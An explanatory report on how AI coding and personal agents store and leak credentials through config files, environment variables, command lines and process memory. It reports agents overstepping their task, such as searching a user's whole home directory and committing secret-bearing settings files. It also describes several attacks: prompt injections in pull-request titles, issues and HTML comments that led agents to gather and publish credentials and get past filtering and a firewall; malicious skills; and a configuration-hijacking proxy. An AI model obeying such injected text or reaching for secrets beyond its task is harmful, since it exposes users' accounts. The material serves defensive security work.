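# How AI agents leak access tokens through shared files, environment variables and sessions

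## How agent products hold and use credentials

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer or in an online account. A coding assistant edits files and runs tests, a personal agent on the user's machine sorts mail or books appointments, and a hosted agent service does similar work on the provider's computers. To act for someone, an agent needs credentials, which are secrets that prove the right to use an account or service, such as passwords, API keys, tokens or private keys. The user typically logs in once or pastes a key, and the product stores the secret for next time.

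A credential leaks when it reaches a program, person or log that doesn't need it. Agent products make this easy because they often run several agents, add-ons and sessions under one user account, and ordinary operating systems separate accounts from each other far better than they separate programs within an account.

### The parts of an agent product

A language model takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or contact a website itself. A separate program, the harness, calls the model, runs the tools it requests and sends the results back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code glossary describes that coding assistant as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* also classes OpenAI's Codex as a coding harness, and gives the personal agent OpenClaw as an example of a harness with wider uses.

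A tool is an action that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or searching the web. The shell tool has the widest reach. It runs commands as if a person had typed them in a terminal, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says that "if you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

Users can extend the harness with skills and MCP servers. A skill is a set of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to perform a particular kind of task. The harness adds the instructions to the model's context and runs the scripts when the model, following those instructions, calls them. An MCP server is a program that provides more tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting agents to outside services. The harness starts some MCP servers as processes on the same machine, and others run elsewhere on the network.

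An agent may also start a subagent, a second agent that does part of its task and reports back. All of this happens within a session, one continuous run of an agent on a task, with its own conversation history. Subagents and new sessions normally begin without the earlier conversation, and it is tempting to take that for a security boundary. It separates text, though, and leaves files where they were. Claude Code saves every message, tool call and result in a plaintext file under the user's home directory. A later session can open that file with a shell command unless a permission rule or a sandbox prevents it. (A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach.)

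### One tool call from start to finish

When a user asks a coding agent to open a pull request (a proposal to merge new code into a project on a hosting service such as GitHub), the harness sends the model the conversation and a description of the available tools. That request includes a credential for authorizing or billing use of the model, but this credential does not give access to GitHub.

The model replies with a structured tool call, which contains the name of the shell tool and the command to run, but no token. The harness checks the command against its permission rules, may ask the user for approval, and starts the command as a new process. This process is a small client program for the hosting service. It finds the Git token in a configuration file or in an environment variable, a named value that a process passes to the programs it starts. The client copies the token into its own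 memory and then into the header of a web request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) sets out the usual form of this header, which is "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the token. The hosting service checks that the token is valid and permits the action, opens the pull request and sends a reply. The client prints the outcome, and the harness adds the printed text to the conversation for the model to read.

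The model never needed the token. During the call, the token was in the laptop's storage, the client program's memory and the request to the service. But the harness adds whatever a command prints to the conversation, so if the client prints its token in an error message, the token goes to the model's provider with the next request and remains in the saved history.

A single command can also start a long chain of other programs. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues describe an agent that runs `make` to build a project. The user sees only the word "make" when approving the command, but a script buried in the build leaks the user's private key.

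When an agent product uses an MCP server, the harness passes the tool call to the server, which sends the authenticated request to the outside service. Under the authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2025), servers that run locally over standard input and output should take credentials from their environment. Servers that the harness reaches over the web should follow a login scheme based on OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens. Those rules govern access to the MCP server. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) points out that the specification doesn't cover how the server authenticates to the outside service. The server can use an API key or an OAuth token for this, so one tool call may depend on two credentials in two places. Some products keep the secret out of the agent's reach with a credential proxy, a separate program that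 holds the credential and adds it to approved requests.

### API keys, access tokens, refresh tokens and session tokens

An API key is a string that a service issues to an account and a program sends with each request. It is the simplest credential to set up, but it isn't tied to a particular task and often stays valid until somebody revokes it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) rates static API keys as coarse, because they give access to an endpoint or a whole account, and reports that they are replaced manually and irregularly.

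OAuth was designed to replace the practice of giving passwords to other companies' applications. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with that practice: the application had to store the password, it gained far more access than it needed, and the user could revoke its access only by changing the password, which cut off every other application too. With OAuth, a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos logs in at a server that the photo site trusts. That server issues the printing service an access token, which grants limited permissions for a limited time. The printing service sends the token with each request and never receives the password.

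Access tokens often expire after about an hour; the sample response in Jones and Hardt's standard shows a lifetime of 3,600 seconds. The server may also issue a refresh token so that the user doesn't have to log in again every hour. The application keeps the refresh token and sends it only to the server that issued it, in exchange for a new access token. A stolen access token works only until it expires, but a thief who copies a refresh token may be able to get new access tokens for as long as the user's authorization lasts. The server can also require the application to prove its identity, but Hardt assumes that anyone can extract the secrets built into software on a user's own device.

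A session token keeps a user or agent logged in to a product. For example, a website checks the password once, sets a browser cookie, and then treats anyone who presents that cookie as the person who logged in. "Session" here means the login, which may outlast many agent sessions or end in the middle of one.

In practice, most of these secrets are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, with no further proof of identity. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that a service receiving a valid API key cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes giving agents hardware-held keys instead, describes their current credentials as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". "Ambient" is a term from operating-system security, and the property it describes is why one program can so easily pick up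 a token meant for another.

### User accounts and ambient authority

A process is a running program. The operating system runs every process under a user account, normally that of the person who started it, and any program the process starts inherits the same account. Each file has an owner and permissions that determine which accounts may read or change it. When a process tries to open a file, the system checks the process's account against the file's permissions. It does not ordinarily check which program is making the request or why.

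If Alice and Bob have separate accounts on one computer, Bob's programs cannot read Alice's private files, but any program Alice starts can usually read all of them. The standard advice is to make a token file readable only by its owner. This keeps Bob's programs out but doesn't protect the token from other programs running as Alice.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) traces this coarseness to the way permission lists work. A list names who has access, and somebody has to keep the names current. People and accounts change slowly, but processes start and stop constantly, so in practice systems group all of a user's processes under the user's name. The paper defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. For example, a program that opens a file on Unix presents no credential for that file. It has permission if the account it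 runs under does, even if nobody granted that access for a particular purpose.

A program has to present a bearer token to use it, so the token itself is not ambient authority. The problem is where applications store it. A service may issue a token with narrow permissions to one named application, which may then save it in a file that every program on the account can read.

This weakness predates agents by decades. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs only to draw in its window, receive clicks and save a score, yet runs with all of the user's authority and could search the user's email. The paper also compares two Unix commands that can copy a file. With `cp`, the user passes file names as text, so the program must already have the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat`, the user's shell opens the two files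 first and gives the program access to only those. Agents mostly work like `cp`. The model produces a string, and the tool that receives it needs standing permission to act on whatever the string names.

Agents make credential exposure a larger problem than ordinary programs do. The programmers of a game such as Solitaire decide in advance what it will do, while an agent composes its commands as it runs, partly from text it has just read. An agent also starts many helpers, including tool processes, subagents and MCP servers. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), a study of agents as operating systems, found that every one of these inherits the credentials in the agent's environment variables and configuration files, and that any process under the same account can read those credentials. Cloud agents also pick up credentials from the environment they run in, including API keys, tokens and certificates,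 according to *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026).

### Three programs on one laptop

For example, suppose a user runs a coding agent and a mail agent on a laptop under the same account. The coding agent has a Git token for pushing code to the user's repositories and a cloud key, which is an API key that can start and stop servers at a cloud provider. The mail agent has a refresh token for the user's mailbox. The user has also installed a weather skill, which consists of a page of instructions and a short script that fetches a forecast from a public website.

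The weather skill can read all three credentials, although it needs none of them. Whichever agent loads the skill, its script runs as a process under the user's account, which has permission to open the files containing the Git token, the cloud key and the refresh token. The script therefore does not have to break any protection, and it can read tokens that belong to agents other than the one that loaded it.

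*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) also uses a weather skill as an example of an add-on that should not have access to private email. It proposes permissions like those on a phone, where an app declares what it needs and the user grants or refuses it. Account-wide access is a design choice that phone makers have already moved away from. However, according to the paper, users tire of approving requests and grant too much, which a malicious skill can exploit.

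### Four ways a leak starts

A careless agent can leak credentials without an attacker. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to find a database file within a project but searched the user's entire home directory. On the example laptop, a search like that by the coding agent would include the folder where the mail agent keeps its refresh token. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a real leak by a coding assistant that kept reading whole configuration files over ten sessions.

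**An agent misled by prompt injection.** Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that an agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. A stranger's email might tell the mail agent to find cloud keys and send them to some address. The stranger has no access to the laptop, but the mail agent does, and it can also reach the coding agent's files. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file and also wrote its output wherever the user asked. If a user named the billing file as the output location, the compiler would overwrite it, because it acted on authority from two sources and had no way to keep them apart.

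It is hard to say how often either of these causes a leak. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and attributed 130 to a model taking a wrong action and 21 to prompt injection. Most of the reports concern overwritten or deleted files, so these counts don't show which cause leaks more credentials. Of the 207 reports that involved confirmed damage or a demonstrated attack, only 17% were leaks of secrets. People also notice a missing folder much sooner than a copied token, so public reports probably undercount token theft.

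**A malicious skill** puts the attacker's code on the machine, so the attacker doesn't need to fool the model. The weather script can read the token files and upload them along with its request for the forecast. Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* (2026) reports a campaign of this sort. This category overlaps with prompt injection, because a skill's written instructions can also tell the agent to hand over a secret. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found credential leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills they sampled, and judged that 83 were built to steal and 437 were negligent. Negligent skills belong with the careless agent, since nobody intended the leak.

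**Another customer of a hosted service.** A provider that runs agents for many customers keeps credentials for all of them, so it has to make sure that each agent can use only its own customer's. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which a proxy receives a token tied to the session, looks up the matching credential in a vault and calls the outside service. An error in that matching could let one customer's agent act on another customer's account. *aiAuthZ* (2026) addresses a related weakness. Its gateway identifies the active user from a message signed with that user's own key instead of relying on the harness. Anthropic's account mentions no leak between customers, and the risk is inferred from how such services are built.

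## Tokens stored in configuration files

Most agent products write credentials to the same path on every computer, so the weather script on the example laptop can read them without having to search. Netwrix's *Your AI coding assistant is leaking secrets* (2026) reports that many of the 14 AI tools it covers keep credentials in the user's home directory as plaintext JSON, a common text format for structured data.

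### From login to file

Users usually log in to a coding agent by approving the login in a browser. The provider's server then sends an access token and a refresh token to the program on the user's computer. The program has to save at least the refresh token, or the user would have to log in again after every restart. On Linux, Claude Code saves both tokens and the access token's expiry time in the home directory, in `~/.claude/.credentials.json`. The next session reads the tokens from that file.

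To use an API key, the user copies it from the service's website and pastes it into the product's settings, with no browser login. Continue, an open-source coding assistant, accepts references to environment variables, but by default it stores the actual key for each configured model provider in `~/.continue/config.json`.

To connect an MCP server, the user adds an entry to the settings file of the MCP client, the program that connects to the servers. The entry contains the command that starts the server and the environment variables to pass to it, which often include a token for an outside service. Netwrix gives an example of a single file that contains a GitHub token, an Azure token, a Slack token and a database password, so any program that reads the file can access all four services.

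Netwrix points out that infostealers, malware that collects credentials, already look for browser cookies and cloud keys, so their makers would only have to add a few file paths to collect agents' tokens too. If someone copies Claude Code's credential file to another computer, Claude Code will use it there.

### Locations by product

Operating systems have encrypted stores for secrets, generally called keychains: Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows, and GNOME Keyring or KWallet on most Linux desktops. Some agent products use keychains, and others use them on one system but write plain files on another. The table gives the locations that Netwrix listed in May 2026.

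| Product and secret | macOS | Windows | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, login tokens | Keychain | plaintext file, Windows access controls | plaintext file, mode 600 |
| GitHub Copilot, login token | Keychain | Credential Manager | system keyring, or a plaintext file if there is none |
| Claude Desktop, MCP settings | plaintext file, often mode 644 | plaintext file | plaintext file |
| Cursor, MCP settings | plaintext file | plaintext file | plaintext file |
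| Continue, API keys | plaintext file | plaintext file | plaintext file |
| OpenClaw, login tokens and API keys | plaintext file, mode 600 | plaintext file | plaintext file, mode 600 |

The same product may protect some tokens and leave others in plain text. Claude Code puts its login tokens in the Keychain on a Mac, but it reads the user's MCP settings from its global config file, `~/.claude.json`, and any token the user pastes into those settings stays in plain text. Cline, an add-on for the VS Code editor, encrypts its API keys but not its MCP settings. OpenClaw gives each agent its own credential file but keeps them all in one folder under the same home directory.

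### What file mode 600 stops

A file's mode on Linux or macOS is three digits, which set the permissions for the file's owner, a group of accounts and everyone else, in that order. Each digit is the sum of the permissions granted, where read is 4, write is 2 and execute is 1. Mode 600 therefore lets the owner read and write the file and gives other accounts no access. Mode 644 lets every account read it.

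Suppose Alice's credential file has mode 600 and one of Bob's programs tries to open it. The operating system compares the account number of Bob's process with that of the file's owner. The numbers differ and Bob isn't in the file's group, so the system applies the last digit, 0, and denies access. If Alice's mail agent runs a command that prints the same file, that process has Alice's account number, so the system applies the first digit, 6, and opens the file. The mode can't limit access to just one of Alice's programs, such as Claude Code.

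Netwrix lists the exposure of stored credentials to agents among OpenClaw's known issues. OpenClaw redacts secrets when an agent requests the configuration through the built-in command, but an agent with a shell or file tool can print the credential file and see them all.

Mode 600 is still useful on a shared server, but products sometimes fail to set it. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP*, published in April 2025, found mode 644 on Claude Desktop's configuration file on macOS and on the conversation logs of the coding tools Cursor and Windsurf. The system also applies the permissions of the folders above a file, and macOS normally closes a user's Library folder, where Claude Desktop keeps its configuration file, to other ordinary accounts. Calling that file "world-readable" therefore probably overstates the danger from Bob. Programs running as Alice can read it under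 either mode.

WSL, a Microsoft feature that runs Linux inside Windows, shows the Windows drive to Linux programs with mode 777 by default, which gives all users read, write and execute permission. Netwrix found that any Linux process can therefore read a credential file that is protected on the Windows side.

### What a keychain adds

A keychain encrypts the token on disk and releases it after the user has logged in. Someone who steals the laptop's drive or finds an old backup can't read the token without the user's password or a key held in the machine. Because the token is no longer in a text file, an agent that reads configuration files while looking for something else won't come across it, and nobody can commit it to a code repository by mistake.

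A keychain gives much weaker protection against a hostile program running under the same account. The agent product must retrieve its token without prompting the user each time, so the keychain has to release the token to at least one process on that account. Whether other programs can also read it depends on the operating system. macOS can tie an item to particular applications and ask the user before another program reads it. Windows and the common Linux keyrings generally don't distinguish between programs run by the same logged-in user.

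Restricting a secret to one application can still fail if that application runs extensions. VS Code encrypts the secrets of its extensions, including Copilot and Cline, in a database and keeps the encryption key in the keychain. But it doesn't sandbox extensions, and according to Netwrix a malicious one can fetch the key and decrypt the other extensions' secrets. Netwrix concludes that the encryption protects against someone reading the disk offline, but not against processes running as the same user. That is slightly too broad for macOS in general, but fair for VS Code's design.

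Command-line tools that retrieve keys from secure storage can also expose them to an agent. In *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials*, an article for the security company Trend Micro, Oliveira and Fiser built a small script that saves a key for the project-tracking service Jira in the system keychain with a `set` command and retrieves it with `get`. This is clearly better than keeping the key in a text file, but an agent with a shell tool could run `get` itself. If the keychain trusts the script, the agent's request looks the same as a legitimate one.

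A product may also fall back to a file without the user noticing, as Copilot does on Linux systems that lack a keyring. Reports on the same tool can therefore disagree. Oliveira and Fiser praise GitHub's command-line client for using the keychain by default, but Netwrix lists a plaintext file for it on all three operating systems. They may have looked at different versions or setups, so anyone relying on keychain storage should check their machine for the file.

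### How common plaintext storage is among MCP servers

Two reviews from 2025 are usually cited as evidence that MCP has a storage problem. One of them, by Trail of Bits, gives examples but no count. It found long-term API keys stored in plain text with the official servers for GitLab, Google Maps and Postgres, and with third-party tools such as a connector for the design service Figma. The Figma server let users set their token through a tool call, which put the token in the chat history. It then saved the token to a file with a function whose default mode is 666, which lets other accounts read and write the file unless the system tightens this default. An attacker could then replace the user's token with one for the attacker's own Figma account, and the user would save confidential designs there.

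Using data up to July 2025, Oliveira and Fiser collected the source code of 19,402 MCP servers and found that 9,294 (48%) recommended passing secrets in a `.env` file. A `.env` file is a plaintext list of environment variables that a program loads when it starts.

The other 52% were not necessarily safe, because the alternative that Oliveira and Fiser describe is to write the secret directly into a JSON configuration file, which they consider just as bad. The figure counts what servers recommend, not what users installed, so it doesn't measure how many people had exposed tokens. Netwrix overstates the finding when it says that nearly half of all MCP server setups pass credentials to the server at launch. The count does show that in mid-2025 plaintext files were standard advice across a large part of the MCP ecosystem, and a new user following the instructions would normally end up with one.

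Alternatives have since become easier to find, though defaults have changed less. The protocol had already added OAuth in March 2025, but Trail of Bits noted that many outside services didn't support it. Oliveira and Fiser found no way for Claude Desktop to refer to a secret in a keychain, so they had to write a second script that fetched the secret and started the server. By May 2026 OpenClaw offered references to outside secret stores and a command that removes existing plaintext values, but users have to turn this on. Netwrix still found Claude Desktop's MCP settings in plain text on every system, often with the same mode 644 on macOS that Trail of Bits had reported a year earlier. Netwrix's 2026 article takes its overall rate of plaintext storage, 48%, from a 2025 measurement by Trend Micro.

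### An attack that edits the configuration file

A program that can write to a configuration file may not need to read the token in it. In May 2026 the security company Mitiga published an attack on Claude Code that works by changing where the token goes. (Claude Code's MCP settings include the web address of each remote server, and the harness sends the user's token to whatever address it finds there.)

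Mitiga's *Stealing MCP Tokens in Claude Code* (2026) describes an attack that begins with a malicious package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. When installed, the package runs a script that edits `~/.claude.json` to mark common project folders as trusted, so that Claude Code won't ask the user before running commands contained in those projects. One of these commands then replaces an MCP server's address with that of a proxy the attacker controls. When Claude Code next connects, its token for the outside service passes through the proxy. The proxy forwards the request, so the user sees nothing wrong.

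The command runs again whenever Claude Code starts in the project. If the user corrects the address, the command changes it back. If the user rotates the token (cancels it and gets a new one), the new token goes through the proxy too. Mitiga therefore advises removing the command and the altered settings before rotating any tokens. The outside service can't easily notice the theft because it receives a valid token. Mitiga also showed that an attacker could use the stolen token through Claude Code, so that the requests came from Anthropic's network addresses.

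Mitiga reported the attack on April 10, 2026, and Anthropic replied two days later that it was out of scope. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code OAuth Tokens Can Be Stolen Through Stealthy MCP Hijacking* says the reason was that the user had already consented to what might happen next. Mitiga calls this decision defensible, because the victim must first run the attacker's code, which could do a great deal of harm without Claude Code. But it argues that this attack keeps collecting tokens after installation, unlike an ordinary malicious package, which takes what it can find while being installed.

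The attack doesn't seem to break a security boundary, since the operating system never separated the npm package from Claude Code's settings. But one file, `~/.claude.json`, held the trust decisions, the server addresses and, according to Mitiga, the MCP OAuth tokens in plain text. Any program running under the user's account could write to it. Netwrix describes a bug report in which the tokens were in the macOS Keychain instead, so their location may vary by system or version. The location makes little difference to this attack, because a keychain protects a token while it is stored, and here Claude Code takes the token out and sends it to the wrong address.

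Anthropic did fix a related flaw. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), a settings file in a repository could make Claude Code send its model requests to an attacker's server. Just opening the repository could leak the user's Anthropic API key, because Claude Code sent these requests before asking whether the user trusted the project.

### How the files reach other computers

File permissions protect a configuration file only on the machine that enforces them, and configuration files are often copied elsewhere. Trail of Bits warns that backup software may copy MCP settings to cloud storage, where the provider can read them, as can other people if the storage is misconfigured. Even if the original file has mode 600, access to the backup depends on the backup account.

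VS Code's settings synchronization can keep a user's preferences identical on several computers by uploading them to an online account. Netwrix found that this feature includes Cline's plaintext MCP settings, so a user who turned it on to carry over a color theme may also have uploaded a database password.

Version control spreads files furthest. Developers use Git to record every version of a project, and a repository on GitHub may be public. Some agent settings are meant to be stored in the repository. Check Point Research explains that anyone who copies a project with a `.claude/settings.json` file gets the team's Claude Code settings, and the same goes for `.mcp.json`, which lists the project's MCP servers. If a developer puts a token directly into one of these files, everyone with access to the repository gets it. Deleting the token later doesn't help much, because it remains in Git's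 history and in any copies made in the meantime.

Other files are supposed to stay on one machine but end up in the repository. ironPeak's *Leaking secrets from the claud* (2026) warned in February that coding assistants collect secrets in hidden project folders and that developers push these folders to public GitHub. In November, a much larger search quantified the problem for one product.

### Secrets in saved command approvals

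Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it adds a rule to `.claude/settings.local.json` in the project folder. The rule is either a pattern that covers a family of commands or the exact command. If the rule is an exact command that contains a password, such as one the agent needed to query a database, the user has also saved the password in that file, probably without realizing it.

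The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for these files and published the results in early November 2026. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies of the file, 1,122 of which contained a total of 1,379 different secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) adds 1,160 secrets from older versions in Git's history, the shared settings file and agent transcripts that people had stored in their repositories. In total, Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

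More than a third of the secrets in the current files give direct access to a database. The files also contained 43 logins for public servers, 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab and npm, and 23 keys for Amazon's cloud. Apiiro counted a string as a secret if it either had a known key format or was a password or token next to the address of a public server, and an AI reviewer agreed. Apiiro didn't test the secrets, so some may no longer have worked, though one company confirmed that its key was live. The search covered only public repositories, so the count excludes private repositories and files that never left a laptop.

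About 1% of the files contained a secret, but the share rose with file size. KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a German report on the research, says that one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held a real secret, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Each permanent approval adds a line to the file, so the risk is highest for people who rely on the agent most.

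Claude Code does try to keep the file out of Git. When it first writes the file in a repository, it adds the name to a list of files that Git ignores on that computer. KIberblick describes three situations in which this fails:

- The folder becomes a Git repository only later.
- Someone copies the project to another computer, which doesn't have the list.
- The file is already in the repository, in which case Git continues to track it and includes every new approval.

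Claude Code doesn't add its settings file to the project's own ignore list, which is copied with the project. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit naming Claude as co-author had changed the file. Apiiro infers from this that Claude itself often commits the file. This is plausible because Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn about `.env` and `credentials.json` but don't mention the settings file. But a co-author line doesn't prove who chose to include the file.

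In April 2026 the security company Lakera had already described the same behavior in packages on npm, where developers had published the settings file along with their code. According to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026), Lakera scanned about 46,500 packages, found the file in 428 of them, and found live credentials in 33 of those files, or roughly one in 13. This rate is much higher than Apiiro's, but the sample is small and the two companies tested for secrets differently. UpGuard, which collected 18,470 Claude settings files from GitHub to study what developers allow the agent to do, described such files as containing no credentials, an assumption that Apiiro's results show to be risky.

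Automatic scanners don't reliably catch these leaks. Apiiro ran two popular ones, gitleaks and TruffleHog, and 215 of the 1,122 files got past both. Such tools look mainly for recognizable prefixes and random-looking strings, so they can miss a human-chosen password in the middle of a database command.

Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code writes the full command to a project file by default. It reproduced the behavior with recent models, as expected, because the harness saves the rule, not the model. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on the forum Hacker News that the product had not filtered out secrets so far. He said the team was considering adding a simple secret scan and having auto mode, which reviews commands in place of the user, catch such cases. The team wanted to build prototypes first, and he gave no date. According to Apiiro, users had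 been reporting the behavior since August 2025 without an answer from Anthropic.

The researchers advise anyone who finds a secret in one of these files to rotate it before cleaning up the repository. When Apiiro checked, half of the affected repositories had exposed their secrets for at least 217 days, and 211 forks, copies under other people's accounts, contained the same secrets as the originals. Rewriting a repository's history doesn't remove secrets from its forks, which the owner doesn't control. To prevent further leaks, KIberblick recommends approving patterns instead of exact commands, and replacing passwords in commands with the name of an environment variable such as `$DB_URL`. The saved rule then contains only the name, and the command gets the password from the process's environment.

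## Tokens in environment variables, command lines and process memory

Replacing a password with `$DB_URL` keeps it out of a saved command, but the program that runs the command still needs the password. The program reads it from its environment, the list of named values that every process has. Agents pass this list on to almost everything they start.

### How a cloud key reaches a weather script

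When one process starts another, the new process (the child) normally gets a copy of all its parent's environment variables. The parent can supply a shorter list, but most programs don't. The copies are independent, so if the parent deletes a variable, children that are already running keep it.

Suppose the user of the example laptop adds a line to `~/.zshrc`, a file that the shell on a Mac reads whenever a terminal opens. The line puts the cloud key in a variable named `CLOUD_API_KEY` and marks it for export to child processes. The key then spreads in four steps:

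1. The user opens a terminal, and the shell reads the file and adds the key to its environment.
2. The user starts the coding agent from that terminal, and the harness gets a copy.
3. The model asks to run the project's tests. The harness starts a new shell for the command and the shell starts the test program, which makes two more copies.
4. The model follows the weather skill's instructions and runs its script, which also gets a copy and can read it with one line of code.

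None of these programs needs the key. Only the cloud provider's command-line client does, and the agent may not use it that day. The script in step 4 doesn't open a file, so file permissions and rules about which files an agent may read won't stop it. Some skills also print their variables, which puts the secrets into the conversation.

Claude Code reads the shell's variables when it starts, according to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, so deleting a key in the terminal later has no effect until the user restarts the program. Users can also list variables in the `env` block of a settings file, which Claude Code writes into its own environment in place of the shell's values. Deleting a variable from the file doesn't remove it from a running session. If a team puts a token in the `env` block of its shared `.claude/settings.json`, the commands that Claude Code runs for each member also receive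 it.

Using an environment variable therefore rarely avoids storing a token in a plaintext file. The cloud key in the example is still in `~/.zshrc`, which any program running under the user's account can open. On Windows, Anthropic's instructions for making a variable permanent use the `setx` command, which saves the value in the user's part of the registry, the system's settings database. Other programs running under the account can read it.

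### Reading another process's environment

If the user starts the mail agent from the desktop, it usually won't inherit the cloud key, because its parent process isn't the terminal. But operating systems let programs inspect other processes under the same account, so the mail agent can still get the key from the coding agent's harness.

Linux gives each running process a directory under `/proc`. If the harness is process number 4021, `/proc/4021/environ` contains the environment variables it started with. Other ordinary accounts can't read this file, but programs running under the harness's account normally can. The `ps` command, which lists processes, can print the same information.

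On Linux, `/proc/<pid>/environ` shows the environment a process started with, so later changes may not appear in it. Anthropic says users can override a variable they can't unset by giving it an empty value in the `env` block. Claude Code's child processes then inherit the empty value, and the weather script no longer finds the cloud key in its own environment. But the script can still look in the harness's `environ` file, where the original value can still appear.

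A program can mark itself as not "dumpable", and the Linux kernel then stops ordinary programs under the same account from reading its environment and memory. `ssh-agent`, the standard program for holding SSH keys, does this. Running commands in a separate process namespace with its own `/proc` also works, because the harness doesn't appear there.

macOS has no `/proc`, but its `ps` command can show the environments of the user's own processes, except for programs that the system specially protects. Windows keeps the environment in each process's memory, so a program that may read another process's memory can also read its variables.

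### Command-line arguments

An argument is text that follows the name of a command, such as the address in `curl https://example.com`. Agents often put tokens in arguments because many examples in documentation do so. For instance, a command that sends a web request may contain the complete "Authorization: Bearer" header, including the token.

Command-line arguments are usually easier to see than environment variables. By default, Linux and macOS show them to every account on the computer, so on a shared server Bob can list Alice's processes and read a token from one of her commands. On Linux, an administrator can prevent this by mounting `/proc` with the `hidepid` option, which hides the details of other users' processes. Alice's mail agent can still read the token because it runs under her account. Windows normally shows the arguments of another user's processes only to administrators.

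A secret passed as a command-line argument can appear in the process list, even if the agent uses a variable in the command. If the agent runs `psql "$DB_URL"`, the shell replaces the variable with its value before it starts `psql`, the client for Postgres databases. The process list can then show the full database address, including the password, for as long as `psql` runs. Some programs overwrite a password in their arguments after reading it, but another program can still see it in the short interval before they do. It is safer to have the tool read the secret from standard input or a protected file.

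### Process memory

A program has to hold a token in memory to use it, even if the token came from a keychain. Languages such as JavaScript and Python make it hard to erase a string reliably, so copies may remain in memory after the request has finished.

Debuggers need to read the memory of other programs, and operating systems provide functions for this. On many Linux systems, a setting called `kernel.yama.ptrace_scope` decides who may use them:

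- **0:** a process may read the memory of any other process under the same account, unless that process has opted out.
- **1:** it may read only the memory of processes that it started, directly or indirectly, or that gave it permission. Ubuntu uses this value by default.
- **2:** only a process with administrator rights may attach to another.
- **3:** no process may attach, and nobody can lower the value until the computer restarts.

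With the value at 1, the weather script can't read the harness's memory, because the script didn't start the harness. But the setting doesn't protect `/proc/4021/environ`, which Linux lets programs read with a weaker permission. An administrator who raises the value to protect agents' tokens still leaves the agents' starting environments readable by other programs on the account.

macOS is stricter. A program needs special permission to act as a debugger, and applications built with Apple's hardened runtime normally refuse such access altogether. Scripts often run in an interpreter that the user installed separately, though, and that interpreter may lack this protection. Windows generally allows a program to read the memory of other processes under the same account. An exception is that a normal program can't read one that the user started as administrator, because Windows gives the second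 a higher integrity level.

| What another program can read | Linux | macOS | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | same account, unless the process opts out | same account, except protected programs | same account, through process memory |
| Arguments | all accounts, unless `hidepid` is on | all accounts | same account |
| Memory | depends on `ptrace_scope` | needs debugger permission, and the hardened runtime blocks it | same account, at the same or a lower integrity level |

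A program with administrator rights can get around most of these limits, and on the standard Linux machines that GitHub provides for automated jobs, any command can get those rights without a password.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack that took credentials from agents running in GitHub Actions. GitHub Actions starts jobs on temporary computers in response to repository events, such as a new pull request. Jobs often receive their secrets as environment variables. A job that uses an agent to review pull requests has the agent's API key, and usually a GitHub token, while the agent reads text that a stranger may have written.

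The researchers called the attack "Comment and Control". They put a prompt injection in ordinary GitHub text, and the agent read it as part of its work. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* describes the results for three agents:

- **Claude Code Security Review**, Anthropic's tool for checking code, obeyed text in the title of a pull request. It ran commands, collected credentials and published them as a security finding or in the job's log.
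- **Gemini CLI Action**, Google's agent for routine coding tasks, obeyed text in an issue title and comments, and gave up a complete API key. (An issue is an entry in a repository's list of bugs and requests.)
- **GitHub Copilot Agent** obeyed an HTML comment, which people don't see when they view an issue normally. It got past the filtering of its environment and the network firewall, and searched for secrets.

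The first two attacks needed no action from the victim, since GitHub started the agent automatically. In the Copilot attack, someone had to assign the attacker's issue to the agent. All three attacks sent the credentials out through GitHub. A firewall has trouble blocking this because the agent needs access to GitHub to work.

All three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated the problem critical and paid $100, Google paid $1,337, and GitHub paid $500 but classified the problem as a known architectural limitation. As a fix, Anthropic stopped the review agent from using `ps`. Guan later told SecurityWeek that the method still works in principle, although an attacker would have to change the text. Guan also said Google had only added instructions to the agent's system prompt. Guan hadn't tried to get around Anthropic's fix completely.

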